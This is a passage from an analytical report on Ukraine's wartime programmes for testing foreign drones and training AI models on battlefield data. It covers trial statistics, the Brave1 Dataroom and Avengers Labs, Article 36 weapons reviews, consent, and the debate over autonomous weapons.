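Here p is the hit rate in the trial (0.7), n is the number of flights (20), and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95%. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If many companies ran such trials, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true hit rate. A buyer who reads "70%" cannot rule out a drone that misses half the time, or one that hits five times out of six. With 140 hits in 200 flights, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

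Luck matters far more with only three attempts. Under the September rule, a drone with a true hit rate of 50% has an even chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 80% still fails about one time in ten. The drone from the company that failed may have been as good as some of those that passed. The seven results are more informative together. If every drone had a true hit rate of 50%, the chance of six or more passes would have been about 6%, so the drones as a group probably hit more than half the time under the test conditions.

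The calculation assumes that the flights are independent and that future flights will resemble those in the trial. Neither assumption is safe in Ukraine. Twenty flights on one afternoon share the same light and vehicle, so a buyer learns less from them than from 20 flights on different days. Software that finds a vehicle easily on a green field in September may perform poorly in snow or fog, and the contrast in a thermal image differs between a cold morning and a hot afternoon. A lightly armoured vehicle in the open is also a different target from a soldier among trees or a "turtle tank", which has an improvised metal shell over its hull. The Russians can change their jamming too. A drone that copes with losing its radio link near the target may never get that far if a new jammer also disrupts its navigation on the way.

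### Why developers want Ukraine's data

Developers can reduce some of these problems by training models on a wider range of examples. A model learns to recognise a tank from many annotated images, in which someone has already marked the tanks. If all the images show clean tanks in good light, the model may fail to recognise a muddy one under a net. Computer simulations can supply any number of images, but Macaulay (2026) writes in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* that the gap between a tidy simulation and a real battlefield can cause sophisticated Western drones to fail. Combat footage also shows how people behave under attack. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI* gives the examples of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone.

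Ukraine began offering battlefield data to companies through the Brave1 Dataroom in January 2026. Brave1 set up the Dataroom with several Ukrainian state bodies and Palantir, the American data-analysis company whose software it runs on. The Dataroom holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine in large numbers. The images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. Developers use them mainly to train interceptor drones.

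Only Ukrainian defence companies can apply, and they must first pass a security check, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 had access by June. A foreign company in Test in Ukraine therefore cannot use the Dataroom in its own name, even though Brave1 is behind both. Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) describes Ukrainian companies training and checking their own algorithms, although its headline could suggest that Palantir is training its own AI on the data. The ministry calls the Dataroom a secure environment but has not explained what a company may take out of it, or how much of the data Palantir can see.

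### From the March portal to Avengers Labs

Foreign companies gained their own route to battlefield data in March 2026, at least formally. On the 12th, Fedorov, then Minister of Defence, announced a government resolution that would let Ukrainian companies and allied partners train AI on the data, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). The scheme had no name at first, and Macaulay could not find out what Ukraine would charge.

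In August the ministry opened a platform called Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies. It is almost certainly a later stage of the same scheme as the March portal, because a government resolution from March contains the terms for Avengers Labs and the Defence Ministry's innovation centre is responsible for both.

The ministry planned for partners to train their models inside an environment it controls, without direct access to sensitive databases, although *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes the portal as giving allies "direct access" to more than two million hours of drone footage. That figure matches an estimate of all the video Ukraine had gathered by late 2024, which Macaulay attributes to Samuel Bendett, an expert on the Russian military. The training set is much smaller. Avengers Labs has 5 million annotated frames, equal to about 56 hours of video at 25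 frames a second. Annotating only selected frames makes sense because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and annotation takes work.

Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. The ministry has already used them to train a detection system for DELTA and says the system finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It did not give a false-alarm rate, which matters just as much, because a system that labels more objects as tanks can find more real tanks while also mistaking more tractors for tanks.

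To join Avengers Labs, a company applies on a website and signs a licence agreement with the Ministry of Defence. It must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no presence in occupied territory and no sanctions against it. Avengers Labs runs alongside Test in Ukraine but has its own application and rules. A foreign company could train its software through Avengers Labs and fly it through Test in Ukraine, but admission to Avengers Labs does not include a test flight.

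Companies cannot download the data or otherwise remove it from the system, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*. Trained models must leave the system in some form for drones to use them. The ministry says that Ukrainian forces already use three developments from the platform on the battlefield. A trained model can sometimes reveal details of its training data, but the ministry has not described the checks on outgoing models.

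The ministry wrote in June that "Ukrainian and international companies" could train models on Avengers Labs, but no foreign partner had joined by then. Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement on access on 24 August. On 25 September the ministry announced that up to 12 British companies would "soon" be the first from abroad to use the platform, alongside more than 30 Ukrainian ones.

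British plans go beyond drones. One pilot project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that can detect intruders at military bases, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data to identify targets and support military decisions (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

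In return, Britain offered Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies. Britain also cleared the manufacturer MBDA to release classified information that Ukraine needs to assemble SCALP long-range missiles. DroneXL (2026) describes this clearance as part of the exchange. The British government announced the two together but did not say that Britain had given the clearance in return for anything.

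## The debate over using the war as a testing ground

Britain's agreement on Avengers Labs involves the same exchange as Test in Ukraine. Foreign makers get access to soldiers, ranges and data they cannot find at home, and Ukraine hopes to get better weapons in return. Critics say the risks are unequal, because a Ukrainian soldier may have to depend on a prototype its maker is still developing.

### Who benefits

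Alexus Grynkewich, the American general who commands NATO's forces in Europe, wants more companies to test their equipment in Ukraine. In August 2025 he told an industry group in Washington that the few that had tried had either learned a lot or "decided to go home because they can't compete in that environment", according to Defense One's *Test your arms and gear in Ukraine, NATO's military chief urges companies* (2025). He expects NATO to face the same environment in a future war. The U.S. Air Force's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe Says NATO Looking to Innovate Like Ukrainians* (2025) reports that a month earlier, at the conference where Fedorov launched the programme, Grynkewich praised Ukrainian brigades for working directly with manufacturers and getting new designs in days.

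His argument is mostly about what NATO would learn. Fedorov and Brave1 add that Ukraine gets useful equipment sooner, and the battle for the city of Pokrovsk shows how much that can matter. Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), a student report for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes what happened there based on an interview with a Ukrainian drone operator. Many Ukrainian jammers there worked mainly on the 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands. When Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, moved its drones to frequencies around 3 GHz, most of the jammers became useless and the operator's unit "took a lot of casualties". The unit posted an open request on Brave1's online marketplace and had broadband jammers within a month. The marketplace is separate from Test in Ukraine, but soldiers in that position would presumably have welcomed a working jammer from any country.

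Critics say foreign companies can collect soldiers' feedback and a marketing claim, then leave without ever delivering anything to Ukraine. CSIS, an American think tank, reports in *Closing the Loop* that Skydio, AeroVironment and three other US drone companies rushed to test at the front by donating a few drones and making brief trips. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that these companies struggled to maintain communication between their engineers and the soldiers. CSIS concludes that makers who drop off a product and then disengage are "of little use". Delegated tests could easily have the same problem, because the maker's engineers never come.

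In *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (2026), Catarina Buchatskiy and Viktoriia Honcharuk of the Snake Island Institute, a defence research centre in Kyiv, attribute this to incentives. They say companies that sell mainly to Western governments respond more slowly to Ukrainian soldiers because Ukraine is not their main market. They also worry about intellectual property, because most contracts leave it unclear who owns the new version if a Ukrainian unit rewrites the software of a jointly developed drone. If a Western company buys a Ukrainian one and moves it abroad, they think the speed that made it valuable could disappear within a year.

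Ukraine's need for foreign designs is also smaller than the launch speeches implied. Columbia SIPA reports that 60% of Ukraine's arms-making capacity stood idle in 2025 for lack of contracts. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk put capacity for 2026 at around $55 billion, of which Ukraine can pay for about $15 billion. A foreign drone that is only as good as a Ukrainian one therefore does little for Ukraine unless it comes with foreign money. Foreign products are more useful where Ukraine has a gap, such as in stopping glide bombs.

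Supporters of closer ties openly appeal to self-interest. In *Partnering with Ukraine*, a report for the LSE's foreign policy think tank, Jacoby (2026) writes that industrial cooperation has "nothing to do with charity" and serves both sides. This is plausible over several years, but in a single test the company gets its feedback straight away, while Ukraine benefits only if the company returns with something better and somebody pays for it. Occam comes closest to a public example of both sides benefiting, since brigades were reportedly trying its software within nine months of its first test.

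### What "combat-proven" means

A company that has tested in Ukraine can try to sell its product as combat-proven. The label has no agreed standard of proof, and at most it means somebody has used the product in a war.

Buchatskiy and Honcharuk say the phrase "tested in Ukraine" risks becoming as vague as "combat-proven". Some companies use it for systems that front-line units kept through several rotations and that the maker revised until they survived Russian jamming. Others, they say, "flew their drone once in a field outside Lviv" and took a photo with an officer. Such a flight is a proving-ground test at best, so it doesn't justify calling the drone combat-proven.

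Even an accurate "combat-proven" label goes out of date. The jammers at Pokrovsk had presumably worked in combat until Rubikon changed frequency, and their maker could still have called them combat-proven when they stopped being useful. A buyer needs to know which version the soldiers used, when, against what jamming, and how often it failed.

Location also affects which lessons apply. Grynkewich thinks the lessons from Ukraine will be essential in any future fight, including one in the Indo-Pacific. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk agree that this is true of naval drones, but point out that Pacific distances are too great for the small FPV drones that dominate in Ukraine.

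*Ukraine's battle-tested tech*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, adds that companies are keen to present their AI tools as a success, while the confusion of war makes it hard to tell how well they work. This is a good reason for foreign armies to ask for figures and run their own trials, but not for companies to stay away. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk suspect that some companies avoid Ukraine because failure there is so visible, and they argue that companies serious about making effective products should go anyway.

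### Whether the tests are lawful

Lauren Sanders, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, wrote in The Conversation in February 2023 that the international rules on testing weapons are unsettled. The main rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2017 that this check, called a weapons review, has to happen before anyone uses the weapon in an armed conflict.

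A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans or restricts that type of weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers and poison. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The reviewer may approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but few seem to carry out the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) notes that Article 36 binds both Ukraine and Russia. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

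#### Whose job the review is

Article 36 makes states responsible for the review, so a company cannot carry it out itself. Some states argue that only the country using a weapon has to review it. Sanders thinks it is unfair and unrealistic to leave this to a country fighting for survival, and she wants the countries that supply weapons to check them.

In many cases both countries would have a duty to review the weapon. If Ukrainian troops tried a drone at the front that the German army was developing, Germany would have to review it as the developer and Ukraine as the user. A start-up that builds a prototype with its own money is a harder case. Its government could say that the weapon belongs to a private company, and Ukraine could say that it has not acquired anything. Ukraine's argument would be weaker, because Article 36 also covers the "study" of a weapon, and a trial by Ukrainian soldiers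 looks very much like study. Buchan argues that states must in any case review weapons before their forces field them, because the Geneva Conventions separately oblige them to ensure respect for the laws of war.

The best-known participants come from Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are among the nine countries whose review procedures SIPRI described in 2017. The announcements about Diehl, Fiducial, Occam and Surtr do not appear to mention a review, though governments rarely publish their reviews.

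Ukraine was still building its own system for the legal review of weapons in 2024. In a report on its compliance with the laws of war, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a planned commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist. The commission would check a weapon first against Ukraine's treaties and then against the general principles of the law, and it could recommend limits on how troops use the weapon. The ministry does not appear to have published the final procedure.

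The plan fits Test in Ukraine badly. The ministry wanted to make the review part of buying weapons, but a foreign prototype may reach soldiers before anyone has bought it. The commission also has no software specialist. Buchan writes that reviewers need not be technology experts, but they must understand how the makers trained and tested a system, and may have to consult the company.

Ukraine has made it much faster to get weapons to the troops. In November 2023 the government cut the time for admitting new models to 20 days, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In wartime the ministry can also authorise weapons that have not completed every test the law normally requires. Neither change proves that anyone skips the legal review, which can be quick. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, said he knew of no backlog caused by the American process, according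 to the Lieber Institute.

#### Prototypes and software updates

A proving-ground test raises few problems under Article 36, since nobody is using the weapon against an enemy, and the results can help the reviewers. The review should come before a front-line test, where the weapon may be used against an enemy.

Products also change after a review. The Lieber Institute suggests that a modified weapon needs a new review if the change alters its mission or purpose, or significantly alters its performance. Redesigning a howitzer shell to scatter smaller bombs would require one, but slightly extending its range would not. By this standard, Diehl could give the Ziesel better tyres without a new review, but arming a supply robot with guided missiles would clearly need one.

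The Lieber Institute proposes that legal advisers serving with the troops make the first judgement and refer doubtful cases to the national authorities. Buchan thinks a commander and a legal adviser can carry out a full review themselves, but he doubts this would work for complex AI, because they may lack the technical knowledge and have no expert to ask.

AI makes the standard harder to apply. Retraining a targeting model can change which objects it mistakes for tanks even though its official purpose stays the same, and its developers cannot always explain the change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in March 2026 that the law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at military targets, and that this prohibition is particularly relevant to opaque machine learning.

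The uncertainty of a short trial matters even more for rare, deadly mistakes than for hits. A drone that attacked 14% of the civilian vehicles it passed would still have about a 5% chance of attacking none in 20 flights if it passed one on each flight (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 flights without a mistake. Start-ups will not fly 300 missions after every update, but they can run the new software on thousands of recorded images in an afternoon. A sensible rule would be to repeat the same image test after each update, using a set with many images of tractors, ambulances and wounded soldiers, and to repeat the legal review if the errors change.

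States have not agreed on such a rule. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in how states review cyber weapons, which also keep changing. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, a few participants wanted the draft text to require new training and technical support whenever developers modify an AI system, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks.

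### Risk and consent

Sanders objects on moral as well as legal grounds, arguing that field-testing new weapons puts civilians at risk, adds to the destruction in Ukraine and may cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers on both sides. She says states should make sure new weapons "are not field-tested in someone else's backyard". She was writing about donated weapons, more than two years before Test in Ukraine opened.

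The programme's defenders can reply that Ukraine is hosting the tests on its own territory while defending itself against an invasion, that it invited the companies, and that Brave1 decides which products to accept. This is a good answer to the complaint that foreigners are imposing tests on Ukraine, but a less complete one on consent, because a government can agree to a test on behalf of people who would refuse. Unlike a patient, who can decline to join a drug trial, a soldier is under orders, and a family living near the target has no say. Ukraine also depends on military aid from some of the countries whose companies apply, which could make it awkward to turn those companies away.

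However, the soldiers would be in danger even without the tests. At Pokrovsk they already had jammers that did not work, and an untried one could hardly have been much worse, provided nobody took extra risks because of it. This argument is much weaker for an attack drone, which can kill the wrong people when it fails.

Current uses of autonomous weapons give some idea of where the risks are lower. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), armed forces generally use them against objects such as incoming missiles, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Using an interceptor drone against a Shahed is fairly similar, although the wreckage may still land on a house. Sending a drone with its radio removed to search a village for targets is very different. In its 2024 report, Ukraine's Ministry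 of Defence cited operators' ability to change or abandon a mission in real time as an advantage of attack drones. Drones lose this advantage when their software continues an attack without a radio link.

The ICRC also says that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because the enemy hacks, deceives and obstructs them. This supports Fedorov's claim that a laboratory cannot reproduce the front. It also supports the other side of the argument, because a weapon's first combat missions are when its makers know least about how it will behave. Testers can reduce the danger by first jamming and deceiving a drone on a range, and by choosing a stretch of front that civilians have left.

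Ukraine has objected to Russia's battlefield testing. Hanna Maliar, then a deputy defence minister, accused Russia of using the war to test weapons still under research, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses banned, untested weapons in Ukraine, breaking international law*. She also made the more serious charge that Russia was using banned weapons. The laws of war apply equally to both sides, so Ukraine's fair claim to be defending itself would not excuse using a weapon that nobody had reviewed.

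The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists Test in Ukraine as a hazard. The entry, *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone*, is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's views. It reports no harm, so it is not evidence that the tests have hurt anyone.

### Autonomous weapons and the length of the war

In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*). The same month, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships.

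Much of what companies test in Ukraine would fall outside the ban the ICRC wants. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. That includes a drone that picks its own targets in an assigned area, but not terminal guidance that only locks on to a target the pilot has chosen. Developers could, however, use the images of infantry in Avengers Labs to train the kind of weapon the ban would cover.

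Few people dispute that Ukraine is speeding up the development of autonomous weapons. According to Ritters, Kyiv shares its drone footage to help allies build better autonomous weapons and to get better AI in return. Project Ploughshares fears that Ukraine is setting precedents faster than diplomats can agree on rules for human control. It quotes a Ukrainian commander who said his country already carries out "fully robotic operations".

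Ukraine's defenders can argue that holding back alone would give Russia the advantage. Five months before Test in Ukraine opened, the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) described both sides as intensifying their efforts. According to Jacoby, each side can copy the other's new weapons within months, if not weeks, so Russia may soon have its own version of a foreign design that works at the front. The design's maker can also sell it to any other country that export laws allow. The programme did not start the arms race, but it probably helps spread the weapons that the race produces.

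There is much less evidence that the tests prolong the war. In *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine*, an article for the American site Antiwar.com, DeCamp calls the conflict a "proxy war" and presents Grynkewich's appeal and the new weapons deliveries alongside Donald Trump's push for a peace deal. Readers may infer that the arms trade is hindering peace, but DeCamp does not show that the tests have affected the negotiations.

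Russian state media make a harsher version of the case. In June 2026 the state broadcaster's site Vesti quoted Yuri Samonkin, a political scientist, as calling Ukraine a testing range for Western arms makers and saying that Kyiv's only aim was to harm Russia. Vesti also reported that more than 400 foreign companies had registered for the programme, a figure it attributed to Mintsyfra without citing a document. The figure is consistent with Hrytseniuk's "hundreds".

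A month later InoSMI, a Russian state outlet that translates foreign articles, published a piece by Patrice Bravo from the French site AgoraVox under the headline "Laboratory of terrorism". Bravo calls Western support an investment in the fighting and says Israel uses the results of tests in Ukraine for attacks from Gaza to Iran. He names four Israeli companies as interested in the programme but gives no evidence that any of them tested in Ukraine. Many of his other examples, including Starlink, came to Ukraine long before the programme opened.

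Both articles are right that Western companies use the war to improve their weapons, and Ukraine openly advertises this. They leave out that Russia's invasion created the testing ground. The programme is also probably too small to be keeping the war going. Jacoby puts Ukraine's output at four million drones in 2025, so prototypes from a few dozen companies can have made little difference to Ukraine's ability to fight.

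A successful product could matter more once factories mass-produce it, as it might then help Ukraine hold out longer. Critics could argue that this prolongs the war, but Ukrainians would see it as a way to avoid defeat.
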